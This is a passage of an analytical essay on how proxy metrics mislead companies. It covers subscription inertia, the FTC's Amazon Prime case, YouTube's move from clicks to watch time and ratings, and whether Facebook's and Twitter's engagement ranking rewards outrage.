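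The economists then built two models to estimate what this inertia is worth to the companies. In the first, subscribers forget about a service and reconsider it only now and then. The economists estimate that a subscriber has an 18% chance of reconsidering in a given month, averaged across the services. At that rate, someone who no longer wants a service will pay for it for five to six months, on average, before noticing. In the second model, subscribers pay attention every month but find it a burden to cancel.

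Inertia raises revenue by 87% on average in the model of forgetting and by 120% in the model of burdensome cancellation. In the model of forgetting, the average subscription to the service with the largest effect lasts 14.2 months, but would last 3.9 months if everyone paid attention. For the service with the smallest effect, the figures are 23.8 and 20.4 months. Both services could report respectable retention, but the second is the only one where it mostly reflects people who still want the product.

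The estimates are limited because they take the people who sign up as given, even though some customers anticipate the problem. In a field experiment with a European newspaper, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain found that fewer people signed up when the subscription would renew automatically. Entering a new card number also takes effort, so some people may have let a service lapse even though they still valued it.

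In *Discussion*, a set of comments on the work, Strulov-Shlain concludes that much of the sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be their customers. How bad this is depends on why they don't cancel. A reminder would help someone who has forgotten, while someone facing a tedious cancellation process needs an easier one. Einav and colleagues estimate that requiring an active choice every six months would remove a little under half of the extra revenue in either model.

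### Amazon Prime

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its paid membership for fast delivery, video and other services. The fullest account is the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), but it presents one side's allegations, and the case ended before a jury could rule on them.

According to the complaint, Amazon judged the department that ran Prime by its number of subscribers. Before checkout, shoppers had to get past a page offering Prime membership. In 2018 a prominent orange button on that page read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it started a free trial of Prime, even if the shopper then abandoned the order, and the trial became a paid subscription unless the shopper cancelled. To decline, the shopper had to click a less conspicuous blue link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The price and the automatic renewal were in small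 print at the bottom of the page.

The FTC alleges that Amazon regularly tested new designs for these pages. The public complaint redacts the paragraphs that follow, but other passages describe what the company knew. An internal memo concluded that "clarifying" the enrolment process was the wrong approach because it would cause a "shock" to business performance. In December 2020 executives allegedly reversed changes that would have helped prevent accidental sign-ups. When Amazon surveyed people who were cancelling, some said they had never meant to join (the percentage is redacted). One employee objected that colleagues celebrated a change of headline colour while "we are not even telling customers what they are signing up for".

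The complaint also says that at a meeting in June 2019, an executive told staff not to address the problem unless they could keep subscriber numbers up. This made the number of subscribers a guardrail metric that would block almost any effective fix. Suppose a page produces 10,000 sign-ups a week, 1,000 of them accidental. A redesign that prevents 800 of the accidents and changes nothing else would show up in an A/B test as an 8% fall in conversions.

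Amazon internally called the cancellation process Iliad, after Homer's long epic about the Trojan War. Joining took one or two clicks, while leaving took at least six, spread over four pages with fifteen options. A button labelled "End Membership" led instead to a page about the membership's benefits. The next two pages offered other payment plans and repeated chances to stay.

The FTC's complaint alleges that Amazon measured the success of this process by the number of cancellations it prevented. That measure counts a member who remembered they liked the free films the same as one who got lost on the third page. Usage records could have helped distinguish them. The FTC alleges that some people who started to cancel but didn't finish used no Prime services in the next 30 days, although the number is redacted in the public version of the complaint.

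Amazon argued that its designs met or exceeded industry standards and were clear to most customers (Fortune, 2025). Even if most customers understood them, there could still be a serious problem. If 5% of 100 million people don't understand a page, that is five million people.

The judge rejected several of Amazon's defences before the trial, including the argument that the law was too vague. The trial began on 22 September 2025 and the two sides settled on its fourth day, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or obstacles to cancelling had affected 35 million people. The settlement also requires a clear button for declining Prime, prominent information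 about the price and renewal, and a way to cancel that is as easy to reach as the way to sign up.

Amazon admitted no wrongdoing, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion in Historic FTC Settlement*. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that Amazon said it had already made the required changes, many of them years earlier. According to the complaint, Amazon made some important changes in late 2022 and April 2023, after the FTC had begun investigating.

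A revised order raised the maximum refund from $51 to $200 and made all remaining payments automatic, according to Lake's *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers*. *Amazon Prime users to receive automatic refunds up to $200* (Dollinger, 2026) reports that the FTC announced the additional payments in September 2026 and that they will continue until April 2027.

### When a conversion is good evidence

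A higher conversion rate is much better evidence of benefit when the new version removes an obstacle to something people were already trying to do. Suppose an online shop's checkout page rejects some valid addresses, and version B fixes this. Sales go up because people who had chosen a product, seen the price and typed in their details can now buy it. The same goes for a faster page or a clearer product photo. In each case, buyers know at least as much about the purchase as before and can refuse just as easily.

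The Prime pages allegedly raised the number of subscribers by leaving people less informed and making it harder to decline or cancel. The Bing bug raised revenue by making the unpaid results worse, so the ads were better by comparison. Longer ad headlines also raised Bing's revenue, but they gave searchers more information about each ad and left the unpaid results as good as before.

A company can't always tell from the design which kind of change it has made, but it can look at what happens after the conversion. It helps to compare the extra buyers with the rest, because an overall average can hide the difference. Suppose version A of the shop sells 1,000 jackets and customers return 50 of them, while version B sells 1,100. If version B's customers return 55, the extra buyers seem as content as the rest. If they return 120, the overall return rate rises from 5% to about 11%, which might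 look tolerable. But version B added 100 sales and 70 returns, so if the other customers behaved as before, 70% of the extra buyers sent their jacket back.

For a subscription, the company could compare refund requests, use of the service in the first paid month, or how many people stay when renewal requires a decision. These measures would take longer to collect than a count of sign-ups. Forgotten subscriptions would still produce few complaints, because people who don't know they are paying are the least likely to ask for their money back.

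## Is watch time a better measure than clicks?

Video services record both whether someone starts a video and how long they watch, so they can compare the two proxies directly. YouTube ranked videos first by clicks, then by watch time, and later added viewers' own ratings. Unlike clicks, watch time reveals misleading titles, but it also favours long videos and includes time that viewers regret.

### From clicks to minutes

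Until 2012, YouTube designed its search results and suggestions to produce views. In a post that year, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube acknowledged that this had rewarded videos for attracting clicks even if viewers then abandoned them. The post mentioned cleavage in thumbnails as an example of how videos attracted those clicks.

Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, described a subtler case in YouTube's 2021 history of its recommendation system. Someone in 2011 wants highlights of a Wimbledon match. The first video's title and thumbnail suggest match footage, but the video shows a fan talking about the match in a bedroom. The next video is another fan, and the viewer keeps clicking until the real footage appears. If that takes four clicks, YouTube counts four views, although three of the videos didn't show what the viewer wanted. Bing's bug inflated the number of searches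 in much the same way.

John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*, as quoted in *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, says Goodrow proposed watch time as the goal in a September 2011 email to YouTube's leaders. YouTube changed its suggested videos in March 2012 and its search ranking later that year. Three Google engineers, Covington, Adams and Sargin, explained the approach in a 2016 paper. The system ranked videos by expected watch time per impression (each time YouTube shows a video as an option). According to hardikp's 2017 summary, the engineers preferred this to click-through rate because ranking by clicks often promoted deceptive videos that users didn't finish.

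Suppose 10% of the people shown a video with a misleading title click on it, and they watch for 30 seconds on average. Its expected watch time is 0.1 × 30 = 3 seconds per impression. An accurately titled video gets clicks from only 4%, but they watch for five minutes on average, which gives 0.04 × 300 = 12 seconds. The misleading video would rank first by clicks but second by watch time.

Views fell by 20% immediately after the change, according to Goodrow's history. The drop could be good news, since the tennis fan who finds the match at once generates one view instead of four. Businessworld reported that most videos with misleading thumbnails and titles began to disappear. Goodrow told Business Insider that as many people were visiting the site as before, though some creators who had lost views and advertising income phoned to say that YouTube must be broken.

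Accounts differ on whether total viewing time rose or fell in the first months. YouTube said it rose immediately. Softpedia reported at the time that it had fallen along with views, even though the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. That 17% rise would not offset a 20% fall in views, which would take a 25% rise. But the two sets of figures may cover different periods and parts of the site, so we can't tell from them whether the total fell.

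In a 2012 post, YouTube treated more viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found. Its tests showed "less clicking, more watching", but a system built to increase watching would be expected to produce that result whether or not viewers valued the extra time.

### A billion hours a day

In autumn 2012 YouTube's leaders set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Efrati reports in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts* that this was ten times the existing level and equal to about 20% of the time people spent watching television. According to a critical column in MediaPost, Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, thought such a clear and measurable goal would energise people. YouTube reached the target in 2016. Goodrow announced the milestone the next year in *You know what's cool?* and said it represented viewers' enjoyment.

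The target made watch time the number YouTube was trying to raise, which is the situation Goodhart's law describes. Creators had already started to adapt. In its 2012 post, YouTube warned them against padding their videos, since viewers might leave, and against shortening them to raise the percentage watched.

YouTube didn't accept every change that kept people watching. In 2015 it started to demote sensational tabloid-style videos on its home page. Goodrow's history says that this raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on such videos. Watch time and viewers' experience may have improved together in that case. But watch time counts every minute equally, and Goodrow also admitted to staying up late watching random videos when a language lesson or a cooking tutorial would have been a better use of the time.

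### Long videos start ahead

If one viewer abandons a ten-minute video at 40% and another finishes a one-minute video, the abandoned video scores four minutes of watch time and the finished one scores one. The short video could not have scored more than a minute, however good it was.

YouTube's original system reduced this problem by also counting what people watched afterwards. If the one-minute video leads to five more minutes of viewing, it is credited with six minutes, while the abandoned video is credited with four if it leads to no more viewing. This assumes that the first video caused the later viewing, which may instead depend on how much free time the person had.

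*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes several other corrections that researchers and platforms have developed. To see how these corrections treat the same two views, suppose half of all views of ten-minute videos last more than five minutes, and only 30% of views of one-minute videos reach the end.

| Measure | Ten-minute video, left at 40% | One-minute video, finished | What it assumes |
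|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time | 4 minutes | 1 minute | A minute is worth the same in any video |
| Share watched | 40% | 100% | Finishing means the same at any length |
| Clicks followed by at least 3 minutes | Counts | Doesn't count | One threshold suits every video |
| Rank among videos of similar length | Bottom half | Top 30% | Long and short videos are equally good on average |
| Estimated time if the video had no end | 4 minutes | More than 1 minute | Finishing shows a wish for more |

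Measuring the share of a video watched reverses the bias and favors short videos. A ten-second clip is easy to finish, while a 40-minute lecture scores only 60% if a viewer gets what they need from the first 24 minutes and stops. Ranking by this measure would encourage creators to make very short videos.

Comparing a view's watch time with that of other views of similarly long videos avoids both problems. Zhan and colleagues, for example, group videos by length and predict how a view's watch time will rank within its group. But if viewers get more out of long documentaries than short clips, a score based only on that rank discards the difference.

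In the last correction, Zhao and colleagues try to estimate how long someone would have watched if the video had been long enough. This makes sense for a song that ends too soon, but less sense for a one-minute video that has shown the viewer how to fix a tap, because that viewer has no reason to want a second minute. No formula can distinguish these two cases using only the length of the view.

### When the two proxies disagree

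The Norwegian broadcaster TV 2 tested two recommendation systems on its streaming service in May 2024. When a film or the last available episode of a series ended, the service offered three things to watch next. One system chose them from the user's long-term tastes, and the other also took account of what the user had just watched. Klimashevskaia, Alvsvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sequential Recommendations in the Wild*, report the results from ten days of data:

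| | Long-term tastes only | Also the last item watched |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 1.73% | 1.65% |
| Clicks followed by at least 1 minute of viewing | 35.5% | 38.4% |
| Clicks followed by at least half the video | 24.2% | 26.7% |

The system that got more clicks led to less viewing. Under both systems, more than 60% of clicks led to less than a minute of watching. Klimashevskaia and colleagues conclude that optimising for click-through rate can be dangerous. A third set of recommendations, the most popular titles of the past 15 minutes, had the highest click-through rate (1.78%) and the least viewing, but it was shown only to new users, who may watch less anyway.

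The second system's advantage in viewing is smaller than it looks. The lower two rows include only people who clicked, and random assignment doesn't make those groups comparable, because each system attracted different clicks. A fairer comparison counts every recommendation shown. Per 100,000 recommendations, the first system produced about 419 views of at least half a video and the second about 440. The whole test showed roughly a million recommendations, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The test gives good reason to distrust clicks, but only weak evidence that viewers watched more overall. TV 2 also assumed that viewing time indicates satisfaction, and didn't ask viewers.

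Zou and colleagues tried to identify time that people regret spending. They define hesitation as being unsure whether a recommendation is interesting, and tolerance as continuing with something that turns out to be unwanted. In their first survey, which had 5,556 valid responses, 94% said they had hesitated over recommended items. In the second, which had 2,879 valid responses, 59% said they felt frustrated or that they had wasted their time when they spent a long time on something and then found it uninteresting. The respondents came from a Chinese website for software developers, so they may not be typical.

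In the A/B tests, the researchers counted a view as tolerance if the user clicked on a video but watched a smaller percentage of it than their average. This accounts for differences in patience between users. But nearly everyone has many views below their own average, including people who are happy with all of them, so the researchers must also have counted many satisfying views as tolerance.

The researchers ran four week-long tests on a Chinese video service with tens of millions of users. The service had been training its ranking system to treat every click as a success. In two tests, the new version treated tolerance as a failure, like a recommendation nobody clicked. In the other two, it treated tolerance as a weaker kind of success. Each treatment group had 80,000 users.

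| Treatment of tolerance | Next-day retention | Total time on the service |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, test 1 | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Failure, test 2 | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weak success, test 1 | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weak success, test 2 | +0.58% | −1.77% |

Users came back slightly more often and, in three of the four tests, spent less time on the service. A company that used watch time as its OEC would have rejected the new ranking in those three tests. Zou and colleagues suggest that people hadn't wanted to spend the lost minutes on the service.

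The results are consistently positive, but they are still uncertain. Zou and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the daily changes in retention ranged from −1.82% to +2.70%. With that much variation, none of the four tests is convincing alone. Retention was higher on 21 of the 28 days, which makes a real effect likely but leaves its size uncertain. As with the crisps feed, return visits alone don't prove that users are satisfied.

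### Asking for stars

YouTube responded to the problem of regretted time by using feedback from viewers. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

According to Goodrow's history, YouTube surveys some viewers, asking them to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. An hour spent watching a video rated two stars therefore adds nothing. Most views never get a rating, so YouTube trains a model on the survey answers to predict how other viewers would have responded, and holds back some answers to check the predictions. That check shows whether the model can predict ratings, but the ratings may still be a poor guide to what benefited the viewer. Goodrow notes that people may be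 very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube still doesn't want to recommend it.

YouTube uses viewers' ratings as well as watch time. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking system for a large video platform that has to balance several competing objectives. People still have to decide how much watch time to give up for higher ratings.

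Predicted ratings are also biased. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* that people tend to rate familiar material higher, so a system that learns from ratings keeps recommending it. Their correction divides a video's predicted rating by the average prediction for videos equally familiar to the user. If a favourite channel's new video has a predicted rating of 4.5 and equally familiar videos also average 4.5, it scores 1.0. If a video from an unknown channel has a predicted rating of 4.2 and equally unfamiliar videos average 3.8, it scores 1.1 and ranks higher.

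The correction assumes that familiarity inflates ratings without making videos better. But people often return to a channel because they like it, in which case part of the higher rating is deserved. YouTube has adopted the method. In its A/B tests, the share of watch time going to material new to the user rose by 0.83 percentage points, while total watch time hardly changed. The confidence intervals printed for the method don't contain its estimates, so the precise figures are doubtful. The engineers still presented stable watch time as evidence that the change had done no harm.

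### Time-spent goals in court

TikTok introduced a prompt that was supposed to reduce viewing and appeared by default after teenagers had used the app for 60 minutes in a day. In TikTok's tests, their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or by 1.4%. NPR reported these figures in October 2024 from parts of a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky that officials had tried to black out.

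According to the complaint, TikTok planned to measure the prompt's success by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". By that measure, the prompt could succeed even if no teenager spent less time on the app. A project manager wrote that the goal was not to reduce time spent. TikTok said that the complaint relied on misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context.

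Time-spent goals came up again in early 2026, when a Los Angeles jury heard a young woman's claim that Instagram and YouTube had harmed her mental health. Reuters reported that the jury saw emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, which owns Instagram, aimed to increase time spent by more than 10%. Zuckerberg testified that Meta used to have such goals but had since changed its approach. YouTube's billion-hour target was already public. Google, which owns YouTube, said the case was based on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which Google described as a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site.

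The jury found both companies liable on 25 March, and the damages came to $6 million. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies have appealed, as Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports. The verdict concerns harm to one person, so it doesn't show how often an extra minute of viewing leaves users worse off. A goal of increasing time spent doesn't by itself prove harm.

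A larger case ended without a verdict in August 2026, when Meta settled with 47 states a week after a federal trial began in Oakland, California. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reports that the states had accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun testifying and defended the company's record on child safety. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani later reported, in *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*, that Meta would pay up to $18 billion.

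Under the proposed settlement, Meta would put a "hard cap" on the time children can spend on Instagram and Facebook each day, and stop sending them push notifications during school hours on weekdays. TikTok's prompt had let teenagers keep using the app after an hour. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction* reports that another trial, over features such as endless scrolling, reached jury selection in Los Angeles on 28 October.

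## Do engagement metrics reward outrage?

People who say social media rewards outrage may mean that outraged posts get more engagement than calm ones, that feeds ranked by engagement show people more outrage, or that authors notice what does well and write more of it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because outraged posts could get more engagement even on a site with no ranking, and ranking could show people more outrage even if authors never changed what they wrote.

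### What people click on

The cleanest evidence about clicks comes from Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012 that became famous for its clickbait. Its editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story, and the site showed the most promising ones to randomly chosen visitors and compared the click-through rates. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) started with 22,743 Upworthy tests from 2013 to 2015 and set aside the many that varied only the picture. That left 12,448 tests, with 53,699 headlines, 205 million impressions and 2.8 million clicks.

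Every headline in a test led to the same story, so the comparison separates the effect of the wording from the effect of the story. The researchers used a standard dictionary to count negative words, such as "wrong" and "awful", and positive ones, such as "love" and "beautiful". In a headline of average length (15 words), each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average rate was 1.39%, so a negative word added about 32 clicks per 100,000 impressions.

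Other features of a headline can matter far more. In one test, two headlines each contained one negative word, but 1.10% of viewers clicked on the one saying that a girl's answer had "crushed" the writer, while 0.60% clicked on the one calling what she said "troubling". Upworthy also randomised whole headlines, not single words, and an editor who chose a negative word may have made the headline more vivid in other ways. The estimate adjusts for length and complexity but can't adjust for every difference between headlines.

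Robertson and colleagues then looked at particular emotions and, separately, at moral language. The table shows how the odds of a click change when a headline has one standard deviation more of each kind of word.

| Kind of word | Change in the odds of a click |
|---|---|
| Negative | +1.5% |
| Positive | −0.8% |
| Sadness | +0.7% |
| Joy | −0.9% |
| Fear | −0.7% |
| Anger | No clear effect (between −0.3% and +0.2%) |
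| Moral | −2.4% |

Headlines with sad words got more clicks, those with fearful or moral words got fewer, and angry words made no detectable difference. The researchers had predicted that both anger and fear would increase clicks. In an exploratory analysis of 24 blends of emotions, headlines that scored high on "outrage" did get more clicks. But the researchers had not made a prediction about outrage beforehand, and with 24 blends, a few are likely to show an effect by chance.

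Matias (2024), who helped publish Upworthy's archive, reports that 22% of the tests probably weren't properly randomised. The likely cause was a caching service that showed everyone the same headline for a while before moving on to the next. Robertson and colleagues reran their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

### What people share

Anger may matter more for sharing than for clicking, because clicks are private and a share tells other people what the sharer stands for. Most of the evidence is about "moral-emotional" words. In 2017 the psychologist William Brady and four co-authors reported that each such word in tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change was associated with about 20% more retweets.

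Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced that result from the original data, then tested six other sets of tweets. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of them. They could add the original study's controls for just those two sets, and the effect then remained in one. They also tested a deliberately absurd theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. The letters predicted more sharing in four of the six sets.

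Large collections of tweets contain many accidental patterns, so a statistically significant result is weak evidence that a pattern is real. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady and others, 2025) addressed this problem by combining a preregistered replication with a meta-analysis of earlier results. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, reports the pooled estimate as 13% more sharing, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 20%.

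The association is therefore probably real on average, but it is smaller than first reported and doesn't hold reliably across topics. It is a correlation, since nobody randomised the words. It also covers more than outrage, because the list of moral-emotional words includes "compassion".

### Facebook's points for interaction

Engagement-based ranking orders posts by how likely each user is to engage with them. The best-documented case is the change Facebook (now Meta) made to its News Feed in January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being, because research suggested that interacting with friends was better for people than passively watching videos. He expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall as a result.

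Internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 showed a second motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. The company responded with a new metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

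In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz describes how staff chose the weights in little over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and used experiments to estimate how much more people would post if they got extra likes or comments. The weights therefore reflected both what users said they valued and what led them to post more. But the survey asked about kinds of interaction, and one outside researcher objected that it apparently didn't ask about the content of posts or comments.

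At launch, a like was worth 1 point, and an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5. A "significant" comment, with at least five or so different words, was worth 30, as was a significant message or reshare. (Metz gives 15 points for a reply to an event invitation, while Hagey and Horwitz give 5 or 30 depending on the reply.) Facebook could then multiply the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. According to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a very short comment such as "yes" was worth 15 points until 2020.

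Suppose one person posts a photo of a new puppy and another posts a complaint about how people park on their street. The interaction numbers below are invented, and friends' interactions count in full.

| Interaction | Points each | Puppy: number | Puppy: points | Parking: number | Parking: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| "Love" or "angry" reactions | 5 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
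| One-word comments | 15 | 6 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Long comments from friends | 30 | 2 | 60 | 10 | 300 |
| Long comments from strangers | 9 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 180 |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | | 128 | 350 | 65 | 615 |

The parking post gets half as many interactions as the puppy post but 76% more points. Most of its lead comes from long comments, which are more common in arguments than under posts about puppies. Even a stranger's long comment, at 9 points, outweighs a friend's "love". The formula ignores whether a comment is kind, so thirty people insulting each other count as thirty meaningful interactions. The actual feed ranked posts by predicted interactions, but a system that had learned from past posts would have favoured the parking complaint for the same reason.

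### What Facebook's staff found

The change worked by the company's own measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that, in tests from August 2018, it slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. They also report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. However, Metz describes an internal note that lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the metrics that rose. The two accounts may refer to different periods or parts of Facebook.

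In repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. One memo did list as a benefit that posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and that users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares made angry voices louder, and that misinformation, "toxicity" and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

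That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained that its most divisive posts were the ones that spread. One, about things white people are supposedly guilty of saying, had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, so it had an interest in complaining. But a Facebook researcher checked and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other publishers and sites. This may be partly because controversial stories attract both clicks and angry comments.

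Facebook staff proposed weakening the part of the formula that boosted posts people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. Early tests on political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Staff wanted to extend the change. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", which made MSI a guardrail metric as well as a goal.

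### The angry reaction

Facebook lowered the points for the angry reaction in steps. Merrill and Oremus report that from 2017 each emoji reaction counted as much as five likes, because it took slightly more effort and suggested a stronger response. Facebook cut this to four for every reaction in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, low-quality news and false health claims. Staff proposed giving different emotions different weights, but the company rejected this that year. In 2020 it cut every reaction to 1.5, partly because further research found that people disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. That September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2.

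After that, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were just as active on Facebook. The weight on anger had apparently been doing harm without increasing activity. But the published accounts don't give the size of the improvement, and Facebook made other changes at about the same time, such as no longer counting single-character comments. Those changes may have produced part of the benefit.

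Reason (2021) objected that the coverage had left out the "love" reaction. Users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, so at equal weights "love" contributed about 25 times as many points to the ranking. This is a good argument against saying that Facebook's formula mainly promoted anger, but it doesn't rule out the harm that the data scientists found, because the angry clicks were concentrated on particular posts, and those posts rose in the feed. The "angry" reaction was also ambiguous. Zuckerberg had once publicly encouraged people to use it to signal that they disliked something, but clicking it led Facebook to show them more posts of the same kind.

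Quarrels can still rank well when "angry" has a weight of zero. With "angry" at 0, "love" at 2 and everything else unchanged, the puppy photo would score 290 and the parking complaint 515. The complaint would still lead by almost 80% because of its comments.

These findings are reasonably good evidence that the weights in a ranking formula affect how much harmful material people see. They are less direct evidence about outrage, since the company mostly measured misinformation, toxicity and violence. Outsiders also have only descriptions of the results. Researchers have tested amplification more directly on Twitter (now X) by comparing its engagement-based feed with a chronological one.

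### Meta's reply and its policy now

Facebook denied that a ranking change had caused the world's divisions, many of which are older than the company. Lars Backstrom, then a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a dedicated team to limit the damage. Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to think Facebook would push anger for profit, because advertisers don't want to appear next to it, according to a Washington Post article in Stars and Stripes (2021).

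Some later evidence supports the point about divisions. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes three experiments during the 2020 American election. Changing the algorithm for three months significantly changed what people saw and how much they engaged, but had no notable effect on their political attitudes. A feed can contain more outrage without changing anyone's politics, so this result doesn't settle whether ranking amplifies outrage. The experiments also changed only the participants' feeds, while everyone around them stayed on the old system.

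Meta began reducing political content in 2021 after users said they wanted less of it. It found that when it muted politics heavily, views of news publishers fell and complaints about misinformation grew, according to The Washington Times (2023). By July 2022 Meta had settled on a milder approach, giving shares and comments less weight when ranking political posts worldwide.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would bring political content back with a "more personalized approach", as Xinhua's *Meta to phase back in political content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads* (2025) reports. In *Our Approach to Political Content*, Meta now promises to treat politics more like any other subject and allows recommendations of political posts from accounts that people don't follow. Instagram and Threads users can choose to see less political content, a standard amount or more, according to Engadget's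 *Threads and Instagram will recommend political content after all*. Facebook users can choose to see less, and since October 2026 they have also been able to steer their feeds with written prompts, as MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026) reports.

### What authors learn

In 2019, European political parties told visiting Facebook researchers that the new ranking had changed politics for the worse. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works".

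Politicians have reasons to blame an algorithm for their own nastiness, and independent data only partly support their claim. The analytics firm Sotrender examined the official pages of Polish parties for the Washington Post. After 2018, negative posts became more likely to get many shares, which fits the politicians' claim. But Civic Platform, one of the two largest parties, had already become more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and its rival Law and Justice became more positive after 2018. The analysis left out unofficial pages, where much of the fighting took place.

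Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied ordinary users in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They defined moral outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish. They used 26,000 labelled tweets to train a program to recognise outrage, then ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about the confirmation hearings of the Supreme Court judge Brett Kavanaugh, and the other half, who were less political, had tweeted about an airline that dragged a passenger off a plane.

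When a user's outraged tweets got twice the usual number of likes and shares, they posted 2–3% more outraged tweets the next day they tweeted. The effect was smaller for people who had been on Twitter longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. Likes and shares had a weaker effect on negative tweets in general among the political users, and no effect among the others.

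A correlation from one day to the next could have other causes. If a scandal gets worse overnight, for example, people may get more likes on the first day and be angrier on the second. The result held when the researchers allowed for events on particular days, but they still didn't think the tweets alone could show cause and effect.

They therefore ran two experiments with 120 people each on an imitation of Twitter. Participants read a feed of 12 tweets, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average. The odds of choosing outrage rose by about 10% with each round among people who had seen an entirely neutral feed, and by only 4% among those who had seen a mostly outraged one. But the second group had picked up the norm from their feed before receiving any likes, and their odds of choosing outrage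 were already about five to one on the first choice, much higher than the first group's.

In the second experiment, participants with a neutral feed got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post those instead. Likes can evidently encourage restraint as well as outrage, so their effect depends heavily on which posts a platform's ranking helps to get likes. The experiments show that feedback can change what people post, but they probably exaggerate how easily. Participants had an incentive to collect likes and chose between ready-made tweets, whereas someone posting under their own name may care more about being fair or keeping friends. The researchers also measured only what people expressed, and someone can post an outraged tweet without feeling much outrage.

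Together with the parties' accounts, this makes it likely that some authors post more outrage when it is rewarded. It is still unclear how much more outrage a platform contains as a result. The usual A/B test can't measure the increase, because it splits readers into two groups and authors write the same posts for both.

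## Do users say they want what X shows them?

People might want a feed ranked by engagement even if it shows them more anger than they would otherwise see. X, which was called Twitter until July 2023, is a good place to check because it offers two feeds, one ordered by an algorithm and one that lists the latest posts from accounts the user follows. Researchers can collect both of a user's feeds and ask the user about every post.

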